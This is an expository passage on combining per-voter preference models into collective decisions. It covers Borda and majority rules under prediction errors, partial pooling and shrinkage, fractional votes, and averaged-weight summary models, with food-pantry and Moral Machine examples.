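Doubling the number of voters raised the score from 84.3% to 89.3%, although each voter's model was no better. The Borda count adds contributions from all voters, so an error that favours an alternative in one voter's ranking can offset an error against it in another's. If the errors are independent, the typical error in the average shrinks with the square root of the number of voters. Doubling the voters should then cut wrong decisions by roughly 29%. In the simulation, wrong decisions fell by 32% at 30 comparisons and by 33% at 100.

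The same thing happens in a simple vote between two pantries. Suppose 60% of voters prefer x, and each voter's model has an 80% chance of predicting that voter correctly. On average, x gets 56% of the predicted votes (48% from its real supporters and 8% from mistaken predictions about the others). The errors shrink x's lead from 20 points to 12 but don't reverse it. With 20 voters, the wrong pantry still gets the food about a quarter of the time, by chance. This falls to about 7% with 100 voters and one in a million with 1,000.

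This works because the models are equally accurate for both camps. When they aren't, extra voters can make a wrong result more certain.

### A model of prediction errors

Kahng and colleagues analyse how prediction errors affect the outcome of a vote, assuming that the errors follow the Mallows model. Each voter has a true ranking, and the predicted ranking is scattered randomly around it. The probability of predicting a particular ranking is proportional to φ^D, where D is the number of pairs of alternatives that the prediction puts in the wrong order. The parameter φ lies between 0 and 1. When φ is near 0, the prediction is almost always right, and when φ is 1, every ranking is equally likely.

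Suppose a voter's true ranking is a, b, c and φ is ½. The model predicts the whole ranking correctly 38% of the time. It reverses the neighbours a and b with probability φ/(1 + φ), or 33%, and reverses a and c with probability 24%, because that requires a bigger mistake.

Statisticians more often use the Mallows model for voters who all perceive a single true ranking with some error. Here each voter has their own true ranking, and the errors come from the software. Kahng and colleagues think the model suits this use better than the traditional one, because designers train and test preference models on pairwise comparisons, and the Mallows model also measures error by counting pairs ranked in the wrong order.

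To find φ, a designer needs to know which pairs the accuracy figure refers to, because the same figure can mean nearly perfect rankings or very noisy ones. Suppose the models predict 90% of comparisons correctly, roughly the figure for the food charity. If those comparisons were between a voter's first and second choices, φ would be 0.11. If they were between the first and tenth choices, φ would be about 0.71, and the models would order neighbouring alternatives correctly only 58% of the time.

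### Borda keeps clear leads

Kahng and colleagues' first theorem covers pairs of alternatives whose true Borda scores are far apart. Let n be the number of voters, and let k be the position of the alternative that the accuracy test compares with a voter's favourite, so k was 2 and then 10 in the examples above. For any accuracy above 50% and any positive ε, there is a constant T such that if the average voter ranks x at least 2T·k·log k places above z, Borda on the predicted rankings also puts x above z with probability at least 1 − ε^n. Even with ε at 0.9, the chance of a reversal is below 1 in 37,000 for 100 voters.

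The proof first bounds the error for one voter. Under the Mallows model, a prediction moves an alternative up by s or more places with probability at most φ^s/(1 − φ), and the same bound applies to moves down. Large errors are therefore very rare. For x's average position to move by s, many voters' errors have to add up in the same direction. Because the errors are independent, Kahng and colleagues can multiply the voters' probabilities, and the product shrinks exponentially as the number of voters, n, grows. If neither x nor z moves by s on average, a gap of 2s between their average positions keeps them in order.

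The theorem requires a gap because Mallows errors can reverse a close result. They pull alternatives towards the middle of a ranking and shrink some steps more than others. With four alternatives and φ at ½, the average predicted distance is 0.505 places between a voter's first and second choices, but 0.524 between the second and third. Suppose 50.5% of voters rank x first and y second, while the rest rank y second and x third. Then x is slightly ahead in the true Borda count, but y is ahead in the predicted one, however many voters there are.

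Since the theorem doesn't give a value for T, Kahng and colleagues also ran simulations with 100 voters and 40 alternatives. They drew the true rankings around a base ranking, its reverse, or a mixture of the two, then added Mallows errors and counted how often Borda reversed each pair. When all the true rankings were drawn around a single base ranking, Borda made no mistakes for φ up to 0.3. The largest error rates rose with φ, but at every value of φ the error rate fell quickly as the true gap widened. The pattern was similar in the mixed populations.

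### Majority rules can flip

The second theorem concerns majority-consistent rules such as Copeland. For any φ between 0 and 1 and any number of alternatives above two, Kahng and colleagues construct a population in which every pairwise majority is large. Even so, with enough voters, the predicted majorities almost certainly produce a different ranking.

With three alternatives, their construction is nearly the same as the 55/45 example, in which 55 voters rank a, b, c and 45 rank b, c, a. At φ = ½, the larger group in their formula is 55.6% of the population. The table shows how Mallows errors at φ = ½ change the majorities on average.

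| Comparison | True share | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|
| a over b | 55% | 47% |
| a over c | 55% | 57% |
| b over c | 100% | 67% |

The 55 voters rank a just above b, so their models reverse that pair a third of the time, and a loses about 18 votes. The 45 rank a two places below b, so their models reverse the pair less often, and a gains only 11. As a result, the predicted majority ranking is b, a, c instead of the true a, b, c. The predicted majority prefers b to a about 68% of the time with 100 voters and about 96% of the time with 1,000. Adding voters makes the mistake more likely even though the errors are independent and each model's most likely prediction is its voter's true ranking.

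Borda chooses b both before and after the errors, although b's average score falls from 145 to 119 while a's falls only from 110 to 104. But the majority prefers a to b, so this stable result is still the wrong one for a designer who wants the majority's choice.

Kahng and colleagues simulated only Borda, so their work doesn't show how often the winner changes under majority rules in ordinary groups. Heilman's *Noise Stability of Ranked Choice Voting* (2022) gives some idea, though with a different kind of error. Heilman starts with completely random rankings and replaces 5% of the ballots with new random ones. In a three-candidate election, this changes the winner 14.9% of the time under plurality, 15.0% under Borda, 18.8% under Copeland and 15.4% under the Kemeny rule, which picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest pairwise preferences.

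Kemeny is also majority-consistent, so on these numbers Borda has only a slight advantage over the best majority-consistent rules. Heilman conjectures that Borda is the most stable of the fair rules that never elect a candidate who loses every head-to-head contest. But the errors he considers are milder than Mallows errors, because replacing a random 5% of ballots shrinks every majority by about 5% on average and so doesn't systematically reverse any of them. The reversal in the 55/45 example depends on models making more mistakes about alternatives that a voter ranks close together, which seems more realistic.

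### Errors that all the models share

Both theorems assume that prediction errors are independent across voters. The assumption fails if the models leave out something that voters care about. Suppose the pantry models don't record whether a pantry has a refrigerator, and a shop donates 20 crates of milk. Every voter would want the milk to go somewhere cold, but the models can't account for that. All the predicted rankings could then be wrong in the same direction, in which case the vote would be wrong even with a thousand voters.

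A little algebra shows how quickly this limits the benefit of numbers. If each voter's error has variance σ² and any two voters' errors have correlation ρ, the variance of the average error is

ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/n.

Adding voters reduces only the second term. At a correlation of 0.1, 100 voters average out errors about as well as 9 independent voters would, and even a million do no better than 10 independent voters. The proof of the Borda theorem multiplies the voters' probabilities, which would not be valid if their errors were correlated.

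Noothigattu and colleagues note that the Moral Machine features leave out the probability and severity of each harm, so the models treat a likely bruise and a certain death alike. The researchers expect much of the noise from hasty or ill-informed answers to cancel when the system combines the models. That is plausible for careless clicks, but less plausible for a misunderstanding that many visitors to the website shared.

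Sparse data can also cause voters' models to share errors. With 14 answers and a penalty on large weights, a voter's model will tend to underweight features that rarely differ between the options in the survey. If everyone answers the same kind of survey, everyone's model will underweight the same features. Asking each voter more questions, rather than surveying more voters, would fix this.

A pooled model built on the same features would also leave out the refrigerator, so the omission doesn't favor either design. The risk of missing a feature is a reason to spend part of the budget on finding out what people care about before asking them thousands of questions.

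### How stable are people's answers?

So far we have assumed that each voter's preferences are fixed and that only their answers are noisy. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested this assumption by asking people the same questions repeatedly. Participants chose which of two patients should get a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks, with 60 comparisons per session. Six of the comparisons came up in every session, with the patients and their features in a different order. The analysis covered 19 people in one study and 52 in another.

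When almost everyone agreed about a pair of patients, individuals almost never changed their answers. On controversial pairs, they went against their usual choice about 10–18% of the time. Only 5 of the 52 people in the larger study were consistent on all six repeated questions. Haste doesn't seem to explain these changes, since people took longer when they went against their usual choice.

A random-utility model predicts much of this. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a Bradley-Terry model to each person and found that answers were less stable when the two patients had similar scores. Including the patients' raw feature values, as well as the differences between them, didn't improve the fit. This supports the form β·(x − z), at least for patients described by four or five features.

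They also fitted a separate logistic model to each session and measured how often two models agreed across all possible pairs of patients. For comparison, they simulated participants who followed a strict order of priorities without mistakes.

| Logistic models compared | Four features | Five features |
|---|---|---|
| Two sessions of a perfectly consistent simulated participant | 90.3% | 89.3% |
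| Two sessions of the same real person | 84.8% | 82.7% |
| Two different people, using all their sessions | 79.9% | 77.7% |

Even when answers are perfectly consistent, models fitted to two sets of 60 answers disagree on about a tenth of pairs. That disagreement comes from having too few answers and from forcing a strict order of priorities into a weighted sum. Real people's inconsistency adds about 6 percentage points. The last row understates how much people differ, because its models use several times as much data and so contain less noise.

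In a later, larger study, *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) analysed 404 people who completed at least three sessions of 60 comparisons, with eight features per patient. On average, people changed their answers to repeated comparisons 6–20% of the time, depending on the question, and did so more often when some features favoured one patient and some the other. Models fitted to different sessions agreed slightly less the further apart the sessions were, which suggests that some people's priorities really changed.

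Keswani and colleagues then trained models on each person's answers and tested them on held-back answers. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the 153 people who were unstable in both their answers and their fitted models than for the 147 who were stable in both. For the unstable people, predictions usually got worse as more questions passed after training. Collecting more answers from them in one sitting wouldn't prevent that, so the designer would have to ask them again later.

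An accuracy gap of this size could change the result of a vote. Suppose 55% of voters prefer x, and their models are right 70% of the time. The other 45% prefer z, and their models are right 86% of the time. The models would then predict only 45% of the vote for x, and adding more voters would make the wrong result more certain. This could happen if the people with unstable answers also tended to favour particular patients.

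The 196 people with stable answers, whether or not their fitted models were stable, came to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. Keswani and colleagues offer two explanations. People may have been settling on what they really think, in which case the later answers are the better guide. Or they may have been tired, in which case long questionnaires would produce a shared error, with many voters' models giving too little weight to the less prominent features. Researchers can't tell from choices alone which explanation is right, so Keswani and colleagues recommend also asking people for their reasons.

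The separate models still predicted individuals better than a pooled one. Keswani and colleagues trained GPT-2, an early language model, on half of everyone's answers, pooled, and it made more errors than the individual models for both stable and unstable people. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pooling, because the individual models were a different kind of neural network. Each individual model also had roughly 140 to 240 training answers, at least ten times as many as the average Moral Machine voter gave.

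## Can voters' models share data and still differ?

The average Moral Machine voter gave too few answers to determine her own weights, but over a million other people answered the same kind of question. Partial pooling uses their answers to estimate which weights are common and how much people differ. Each voter keeps her own weights, which the model treats as a draw from a group distribution. The software estimates the group's mean and covariance along with everyone's individual weights. The covariance describes how much each weight varies between people and which weights tend to vary together.

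Other fields used this approach earlier. Market researchers use hierarchical Bayes conjoint analysis to estimate how each customer trades off price against other features, from a short series of choices between products. Econometricians use a closely related model called mixed logit, or random-coefficient logit. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, trace mixed logit to two papers from 1980.

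### Between one model and many

Let βᵢ be voter i's weights, m the group mean and V the group covariance. If m and V are known and the group distribution is normal, the most probable weights for voter i are those that maximise

log Lᵢ(βᵢ) − ½ (βᵢ − m)ᵀ V⁻¹ (βᵢ − m).

The first term is the log-likelihood of the voter's own answers, as in a per-voter fit. The second penalizes distance between her weights and the group mean, more strongly for weights that vary little between people.

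As the between-voter variance shrinks to zero, the penalty for departing from the mean becomes infinite, so every voter gets the same weights, m. The likelihood of everyone's answers then depends only on m, and maximising it gives the pooled fit. The pooled design therefore in effect assumes that voters don't differ at all. As the variance grows without limit, the penalty disappears and each voter's weights depend only on her own answers, as in the per-voter design. That design in effect assumes that one voter's preferences give no information about another's. Partial pooling instead estimates the variance from the data.

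The penalty also keeps a voter's estimate finite under separation, when some set of weights matches all of the voter's answers. Scaling up those weights can only raise the log-likelihood towards zero, while the penalty grows with the square of their distance from m, so the penalty eventually outweighs the gain.

The covariance lets the model use a voter's answer about one feature to estimate her weight on another. Suppose the weights on two features have the same variance and a correlation of 0.8. If a voter's weight on the first feature is 1 above the group mean, the best guess for her weight on the second is 0.8 above its group mean, even if she has answered no questions about the second.

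### A test with eight answers per person

*A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) applies partial pooling to the Moral Machine data. It describes each outcome with 24 entries, which cover the characters saved and their status, such as whether they were crossing on a red light. It then converts these entries into 18 more abstract features, such as "female" or "old", so that an elderly woman counts towards both. Each voter's choices follow a Bradley-Terry model with one weight per feature.

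Each voter's 18 weights come from a normal distribution with a group mean and a full covariance matrix. A group could be a country, a culture or a region. As an example of covariance, Kim and colleagues describe a culture that values infants highly and so probably values pregnant women highly too. They put prior distributions on the group mean and covariance, then inferred these and the voters' weights together from the answers. In one illustration, the model used 1,287 answers by 99 respondents from Denmark to estimate a group mean and separate weights for each respondent.

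For the main test, Kim and colleagues randomly selected 10,000 people who had completed at least one session and kept each person's first 13 answers. They trained the models on the first eight answers and used them to predict the other five. They varied the number of people from 4 to 128, doubling it each time, and treated everyone in a sample as one group. They compared partial pooling with three benchmarks.

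| Model | Weights | Better with more people? |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark 1 | One set for everyone, on the original characters and factors | Yes |
| Benchmark 2 | One set for everyone, on the abstract features | Yes |
| Benchmark 3 | A separate set for each person, on the abstract features | No |
| Partial pooling | A separate set for each person, tied to the group | Yes |

Benchmark 3 couldn't improve as more people took part, because each person's model used only her own eight answers. The two pooled benchmarks improved because each new person added eight answers about the same set of weights. Partial pooling improved because more people gave a better estimate of the group distribution, and so a better starting point for each individual.

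Kim and colleagues attribute the model's margin over Benchmark 2 to its individual weights, and its margin over Benchmark 3 to the group structure. The comparisons don't quite isolate either effect, because both benchmarks also ignore correlations between weights. The results for small groups are less informative. One group of four people provides only 20 test answers, so an accuracy of about 75% would have a standard error of nearly 10 percentage points, compared with under 2 for a group of 128.

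The 1,727 US respondents tended to choose faster when the fitted model was more certain of their choice. Kim and colleagues suggest adding response times to the model, which would give it a little more information from each answer.

They didn't hold a vote with the fitted models, and left the aggregation step to methods like that of Noothigattu and colleagues.

### How a dissenter ends up voting with the majority

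Suppose voters choose between a large pantry and a small one that are otherwise alike. Each voter has a single weight in the model, which is positive if they favour the large pantry. If the weights are normally distributed across voters with a mean of +0.5 and a variance of 1, about 69% of voters favour the large pantry.

Under Bradley-Terry, n answers to this question can give an estimate with a variance of about 4/n at best, when the voter is close to indifferent. Treating the error as normal with exactly that variance, partial pooling gives

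estimate = (n × own + 4 × 0.5) / (n + 4),

where "own" is the weight that the voter's answers would suggest by themselves. The group mean counts for as much as four answers.

A dissenter whose true weight is −1 chooses the small pantry about 73% of the time. Her estimated weight averages (2 − n)/(n + 4).

| Answers | Expected estimate | Resulting vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.20 | Large pantry |
| 2 | 0 | Tie |
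| 8 | −0.50 | Small pantry |
| 100 | −0.94 | Small pantry |

After one answer, her model usually votes with the majority she disagrees with. Assuming a normally distributed error is a rough approximation for a single yes-or-no answer, but an exact calculation gives nearly the same result, +0.22. In that calculation, her estimate falls only to zero if she chooses the small pantry.

If the group distribution is right, the estimate has the smallest average squared error of any estimate based on the same answers. But when the software turns it into a whole vote, a voter who is probably slightly in favour counts as much as one who is certainly in favour.

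Statisticians call this under-dispersion, meaning that shrunken estimates are less spread out than the true values. *Empirical and Constrained Empirical Bayes Variance Estimation* (2019) describes it in survey sampling. Bayes estimates spread out too little because they move towards the prior mean, especially in small samples, whereas noise makes direct estimates spread out too much. In the pantry example, the true variance is 1, the direct estimates have a variance of 1 + 4/n, and the shrunken ones have a variance of n/(n + 4).

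The two errors distort the count in opposite directions. The table shows the share of votes for the large pantry when 69% of voters really favour it.

| Answers per voter | Separate estimates | Shrunken estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 87% |
| 2 | 61% | 81% |
| 8 | 66% | 73% |
| 14 | 67% | 71% |

The large pantry wins in every row, so a simple majority vote would give the same result despite the distortion. The result would change under a rule that required 75% support, or one that divided donations in proportion to votes. A rule that averages weights is safer, because shrinkage pulls each voter's weights towards the mean without changing the mean.

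Shrinkage also hides more of a voter's dissent when that voter has answered fewer questions. If the voters who favour small pantries are mostly drivers with two answers each, and those who favour large ones are office staff with a hundred each, shrinkage will hide much of the drivers' disagreement. The staff also have more influence on the estimated group mean, though less than they would under pooling. When the group variance is 1, a person with 100 answers counts about 4.8 times as much towards the mean as a person with one answer, compared with 100 times as much in a pooled dataset.

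### Fractional votes

The fitted model can provide a posterior distribution instead of a single estimate. This distribution gives the probability of each possible weight, based on the voter's answers and the group distribution. The designer can then split the voter's vote between the options according to how likely she is to favour each one. If there is a 60% chance that she favours the large pantry, that pantry gets 0.6 of her vote and the small one gets 0.4. With more options, the software can draw many sets of weights from the posterior, rank the options under each set, and give each ranking a share of her vote equal to the fraction of draws that produce it.

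The mean profile also splits each vote, but that split comes from the noise in the random-utility model, which stays the same size whether the voter answered 14 questions or 1,000. A posterior also reflects uncertainty about the weights, and it narrows as more answers come in.

In the pantry example, fractional votes give the large pantry 69% on average, however many answers the voters give. This follows from the law of total probability. The chance that a voter favours the large pantry, averaged over all the answers voters might give, equals the share of the group that favours it.

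The total can be correct even when individual votes are not. After eight answers, the dissenter's whole vote goes to the large pantry 14% of the time, while under fractional voting the large pantry gets 25% of her vote on average. The fractional total is still correct because voters on the other side also lose parts of their votes. So a voter who wants her own model to represent her might reasonably prefer the whole vote.

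Educational testing uses the same idea. Surveys that compare countries or regions give each pupil too few questions to measure her ability precisely, so analysts draw several "plausible values" of it from a posterior distribution. *Comparing Different Approaches of (Not) Accounting for Rapid Guessing* explains that these values are meant to support valid conclusions about populations, not to measure individuals precisely. *What can we learn from Plausible Values?* (Marsman, Maris and colleagues, 2016) proves that the distribution of plausible values across all pupils approaches the true distribution of ability as the number of questions grows.

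Another remedy keeps whole votes but spreads the estimates out again. *Bayesian Decision-theoretic Methods for Parameter Ensembles with Application to Epidemiology* (2011) describes constrained Bayes estimates, whose mean and variance match those of the true values. In the pantry example, this multiplies each estimate's distance from +0.5 by √((n + 4)/n). After one answer, the dissenter's expected estimate moves from +0.2 to −0.17, and the total is again 69%. But matching the mean and variance may not be enough when the true distribution is heavily skewed.

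Skew can also distort fractional votes. Suppose 60% of voters slightly favour small pantries, with a weight of −0.5, and 40% strongly favour large ones, with a weight of +2. The group mean is still +0.5, and the variance is 1.5. The designer estimates both correctly but assumes the weights are normally distributed. The error variance remains 4/n. The large pantry should get 40% of the vote.

| Method | 8 answers per voter | 30 answers per voter |
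|---|---|---|
| Separate estimates | 54% | 45% |
| Shrunken estimates | 59% | 46% |
| Constrained Bayes | 56% | 46% |
| Fractional votes | 62% | 52% |

With eight answers per voter, every method picks the wrong pantry. With 30, only fractional voting does. It relies most heavily on the group distribution, and a normal distribution with this mean and variance implies that 66% of people favour large pantries. The result of Marsman and colleagues suggests that more answers will eventually correct this, and with 100 per voter the share for large pantries falls to 43%. So fractional votes are a good remedy when the designer assumes the right shape for the group distribution, but they may do harm when a strong minority pulls the mean across zero.

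### Voter types and shared patterns

One way to get the shape right in this example is to replace the normal distribution with a mixture of a few voter types. Each type has its own weights and its own share of the population, and nobody tells the software who belongs to which. Chidambaram and colleagues fit such a mixture with expectation-maximisation, an algorithm that alternates between two steps:

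1. For each voter, multiply each type's population share by the probability that this type would give her answers. Rescaling the results to add up to 1 gives the probability that she belongs to each type.
2. Set each type's population share to the average of these probabilities, and refit its model to everyone's answers, weighted by how likely each person is to belong to it.

With the two types from the last example, if a voter chooses the large pantry once, the probability that she belongs to the 40% who strongly favour it rises to 61%. If she chooses it four times out of four, the probability is 95%. Casting fractional votes with these probabilities gives the large pantry the correct share of 40% on average.

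A mixture keeps a minority's preferences distinct even when each member has answered only a few questions, because the members' answers together determine the type's weights. But it assumes that everyone within a type has the same preferences. A voter with an unusual combination of views gets the nearest type's weights, or a blend of several types' weights, even after hundreds of answers. The designer also has to choose the number of types, and if there are too few, a small minority may not get its own.

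Low-rank models describe each voter as a combination of a few preference patterns learned from everyone, rather than sorting voters into types. One pattern might favour saving the young over the old, and another might penalise pedestrians who cross illegally. With three patterns, the model estimates three numbers for each voter instead of 22 free weights, so a voter's 14 answers provide almost five answers per number. Neural versions represent each voter by a learned list of numbers called a user embedding.

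A low-rank model is a version of partial pooling in which the group covariance allows voters to differ in only a few directions. If a voter differs from the group in any other direction, the model can't represent her views accurately, however many questions she answers. The full covariance matrix that Kim and colleagues used is more flexible because it can make some differences unlikely without ruling them out.

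### What one or two answers can reveal

All these compromises require the designer to learn how preferences vary across the group. One comparison per person isn't enough for this, even with a million people. Chidambaram and colleagues prove this with a population in which half the people have weights β and the other half have −β. Every comparison splits 50–50 whatever β is, so the data look the same whether disagreement is strong, mild or absent. Partial pooling could not estimate β or the between-voter variance from these data.

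Asking each person to choose among three options can distinguish a group that is indifferent from one that is evenly divided. Suppose the options score −1, 0 and 1 on the only feature that matters. If everyone is indifferent, each option gets a third of the choices. If half the people give the feature a weight of +2 and the other half −2, the middle option gets only about 12%, because each half prefers a different extreme. Chidambaram and colleagues use a 2012 theorem to show that, under mild conditions and with enough variety in the options, one such choice per person determines the whole distribution of weights.

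Two ordinary comparisons from each person also help, if the designer records who gave each answer. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, analyse the simplest version, in which the same person answers the same question twice. They compare how often one person's two answers differ with how often two different people's answers differ, and only lasting disagreement between people can produce a gap between these rates.

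In the original pantry example, with a group mean of +0.5 and a variance of 1, about 60% of answers favour the large pantry. Two answers from different people differ 48% of the time, compared with 40% for two answers from the same person. If everyone had the same preferences, both figures would be 48%. If the 60% share were already known from a larger survey, roughly 150 people answering twice would be enough to put the gap between the two figures two standard errors above zero. This assumes that a person's two answers are independent once their preferences are fixed. If people remember their first answer and repeat it, some random variation will be mistaken for stable differences in preference.

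Saravanan and colleagues also consider people who have no preference but have to choose anyway. An even split could come from such people, from noisy answers or from two firmly opposed camps. A designer needs to repeat questions to detect lasting disagreement, and to let people abstain to learn how many have no preference. Their experiments use synthetic data built to match the theory, so they don't show how people would behave in a survey.

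Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) show in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* that one comparison per voter is enough, in principle, to find the average voter's weights, and therefore the option with the highest average utility. This result assumes that utility is a weighted sum of features, that every voter's weight vector has the same magnitude, and that the designer can ask for comparisons in any direction, meaning any mix of differences between the options.

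With two features, each comparison can be drawn as an arrow from one option to the other. A voter says yes to every arrow within 90 degrees of her weights. The average of these arrows points in the same direction as her weights, because each arrow to one side has a mirror image on the other. The designer therefore asks each voter about one random arrow, averages the arrows that got a yes (counting each no as zero), and multiplies by a known constant. The number of voters needed grows in proportion to the number of features and to 1/ε², where ε is the acceptable error.

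This is consistent with the proof by Siththaranjan and colleagues that anonymous comparisons can't always reveal the order of average utilities. Their proof allows some people to care much more than others, whereas Ge and colleagues rule this out by giving everyone weights of the same length. The distortion example, where anonymous data fails because of a small group of enthusiasts, therefore couldn't arise in Ge and colleagues' model.

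One comparison per voter still can't show how unequal people's utilities are, for the same reason as in the β and −β example, but Ge and colleagues prove that two per voter identify the entire distribution of weights. Single answers determine all the odd moments of the distribution, such as the mean and the skew. Each even moment is an average of products of two odd quantities, and two answers from the same voter let us estimate those products. The proof extends to noisy answers, including Bradley-Terry ones. It also means that Chidambaram and colleagues can't claim as much as their abstract does, which describes binary comparisons as insufficient for any finite amount of data per user. Their counterexample only works with one answer each.

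A distribution that can be identified in principle may still take too many voters to estimate in practice. For the third moment with seven features, as many as the food charity used, the upper bound on the number of voters needed includes a factor of about 12,000 if each voter answers three questions, and about 8.6 billion if each answers two. These bounds may be very loose, but asking a third question looks much easier than recruiting that many more people. Ge and colleagues also show that one answer per voter can identify the whole distribution if voters say whether they strongly prefer an option, for almost any threshold of "strongly".

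Much less is possible without features or some other structure linking the options. *Efficient Elicitation of Collective Disagreements* (2026) shows that pairwise shares, and even summaries one level more detailed, can't always distinguish a population with one cluster of opinion from one with two. Pairwise shares are enough if voters follow the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to whole rankings, or if preferences are single-peaked, which means the options lie on a line and each voter likes an option less the further it is from her favourite in either direction.

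Even then, pairwise shares limit what the voters' full rankings can be. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) derives an upper bound on the share of voters who rank each alternative first. The simplest such bound is the alternative's lowest pairwise share, because anyone who ranks it first also prefers it in every pair. In the 55/45 example, this limits a to 55%, b to 45% and c to zero. Since the three shares must add up to 100%, each must equal its limit, which gives the exact plurality result. When every pair among three alternatives splits 50–50, each alternative could have anywhere from none to half of the first places.

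## Can one summary model replace the vote?

Fitting the voters' models separately and tying them to a common distribution both produce one list of weights per voter. The designer can then have the models vote on each decision, or merge them beforehand into a single summary model. Noothigattu and colleagues merged 1.3 million models for a driverless car, reasoning that the car couldn't run them all in a split second.

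### Averaging the weights

They merge the models by averaging the weights. With N voters, the summary model's weights are

β̄ = (β₁ + β₂ + … + β_N) / N.

The designer does this once, in advance. When a dilemma comes up, the car computes β̄·x for each option and chooses the one with the highest result.

In the pantry example, the staff member's weights are −0.1 per mile and +0.03 per point of poverty, and the driver's are −0.3 and +0.03. The averages are −0.2 and +0.03. Pantry x is 4 miles farther away than z and serves an area 25 points poorer, so it loses 0.8 for distance and gains 0.75 for poverty. The summary model therefore narrowly favors z. The mean profile also favors z, with x at about 48%.

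Ideally, the summary model would reproduce the mean profile for any set of options. But a Thurstone-Mosteller model has no explicit formula for the probability of a whole ranking, and Noothigattu and colleagues saw no straightforward way to find the weights that come closest to the mean profile. They matched utilities instead, measuring the mismatch with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

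For an option x, the average of the voters' random utilities has a normal distribution with mean β̄·x and variance 1/(2N). A summary model with weights β gives x a normal utility with mean β·x and variance 1/2. The divergence between these distributions is a constant plus (β̄·x − β·x)². Setting β equal to β̄ makes the squared term zero for every x, so no other weights give a smaller divergence for any option (Proposition 5.1).

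The result is correct, but an average utility doesn't show how far apart the voters are. If half of them put x at +5 and the other half at −5, the average has the same distribution as if everyone put x at 0. Two very different mean profiles can therefore produce the same summary model.

### Why every voting rule gives the same answer

The last step is to apply a voting rule to the profile that the summary model implies. Noothigattu and colleagues prove in their Theorem 4.1 that the choice of rule hardly matters if the summary is a single Thurstone-Mosteller or Plackett-Luce model. The option with the highest average utility then wins, or at least ties, under any rule that is anonymous (treats all voters alike), neutral (treats all options alike) and monotonic (moving a winner up in some rankings neither makes it lose nor makes a loser win). Plurality, Borda and Copeland all have these properties.

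The proof relies on a relation called swap dominance. Option a swap-dominates option b if every ranking with a above b has at least as much weight in the profile as the same ranking with a and b exchanged. For example, a Plackett-Luce model might have scores of 3 for a, 2 for b and 1 for c. It draws the first-place option with probability proportional to its score, then draws second place from the remaining options in the same way.

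| Ranking | Share | With a and b exchanged | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 33.3% | b, a, c | 25.0% |
| a, c, b | 16.7% | b, c, a | 8.3% |
| c, a, b | 10.0% | c, b, a | 6.7% |

The left-hand share is larger in every row, so a swap-dominates b. In these models, this happens whenever a has the higher average utility. The noise has the same distribution for both options, so for any two utility values, a is more likely to get the higher one and b the lower one than the reverse. Summing over all the draws that produce a given ranking gives the inequality in each row.

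Suppose some rule with the three properties chose b and rejected a. In the first row, the ranking a, b, c has 8.3 points more than its partner. We move a below b for the voters in that surplus. For the 8.3-point surplus in the second row, we move b up to just below a, then move a down to where b was. We do the same for the 3.3-point surplus in the third row. These changes only raise b and lower a, so by monotonicity b still wins and a still loses. But the new profile is the old one with a and b exchanged, so by neutrality a must win. This is a contradiction, so any such rule that accepts b must also accept a. The option with the highest average utility swap-dominates all the others, and something has to win, so that option must be among the winners.

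Instant-runoff voting isn't monotonic, so the theorem doesn't cover it, but the conclusion still holds. In these models, swap dominance persists when other options are removed. The option with the highest average utility therefore has at least as many first places as any rival in every round, so the rule never eliminates it, except possibly in a tie.

The summary model also avoids a weakness of Borda seen in the 55/45 example, where adding the hopeless option c changed the winner from a to b. Noothigattu and colleagues call a system stable if removing losing options never changes the outcome. They prove that Borda and Copeland are stable when applied to a single Thurstone-Mosteller or Plackett-Luce model. They want stability because a car would face many overlapping sets of options, and its choices could otherwise look glaringly inconsistent. Arrow's theorem doesn't rule this out, because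 it covers methods that use only voters' rankings, and the summary model also uses the sizes of their utilities.

### When the voters would have chosen differently

The rules agree on the summary's profile because a single model of this kind can't represent the disagreements that would lead them to different winners. In the 19-voter example, plurality chose A, Borda chose B and Copeland chose C. No single Thurstone-Mosteller or Plackett-Luce model can reproduce that profile, since all three rules would then agree. A summary model of those 19 people would send the food to one pantry, but we can't determine which one from the theorem or the rankings, because it depends on the sizes of the voters' weights.

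Kahng and colleagues, who include two of the system's designers, later acknowledged this. They say the rules agree because of how the summary model is structured, and that summarising involves a "possibly significant loss to accuracy".

The summary model can go wrong even with two options, where all the usual voting rules follow the majority. Suppose β·(a − b) is 0.8 for two voters and −2 for a third. The first two each pick a 78.8% of the time, while the third picks it only 2.3% of the time.

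| Method | Support for a | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| One predicted ballot per voter | 2 of 3 | a |
| Mean profile | 53.3% | a |
| Pooled fit to equal numbers of answers about this pair | 53.3% | a |
| Averaged weights | 44.7% | b |

The average of 0.8, 0.8 and −2 is about −0.13, so the summary model picks b. Every voting rule would also pick b from the summary's profile, as the theorem requires, but would pick a from the voters' own profile.

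The summary model follows a recognisable rule, so its choice of b isn't necessarily a mistake. Averaging the weights always selects the option with the highest total utility, without counting votes, and b's total across the three voters is 0.4 higher. Ge and colleagues rely on the same fact when they use the average voter to maximise welfare. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) shows that when a system makes many choices between two options, always following the averaged weights gives the highest total utility available.

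The problem is that those utilities depend on how consistently a voter answers as well as how much he cares, because the Thurstone-Mosteller model gives everyone's noise the same variance and so fits larger weights to more consistent answers. The third voter's −2 could mean that he feels strongly about the pair, or that he reads the questions carefully. If he cared exactly as much but his answers were twice as noisy, his value would be −1. He would still choose b 84% of the time, but the average would rise to +0.2, so the summary model would pick a.

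The mean profile also gives more influence to consistent voters, but nobody can contribute more than one vote to it. An average has no such limit, so if the third voter's value were −20, he would outweigh 24 people at 0.8. Separation is common in the Moral Machine fits, and when it occurs, the length of a voter's weight vector, and therefore the voter's influence on the average, depends on the software or on the designer's penalty.

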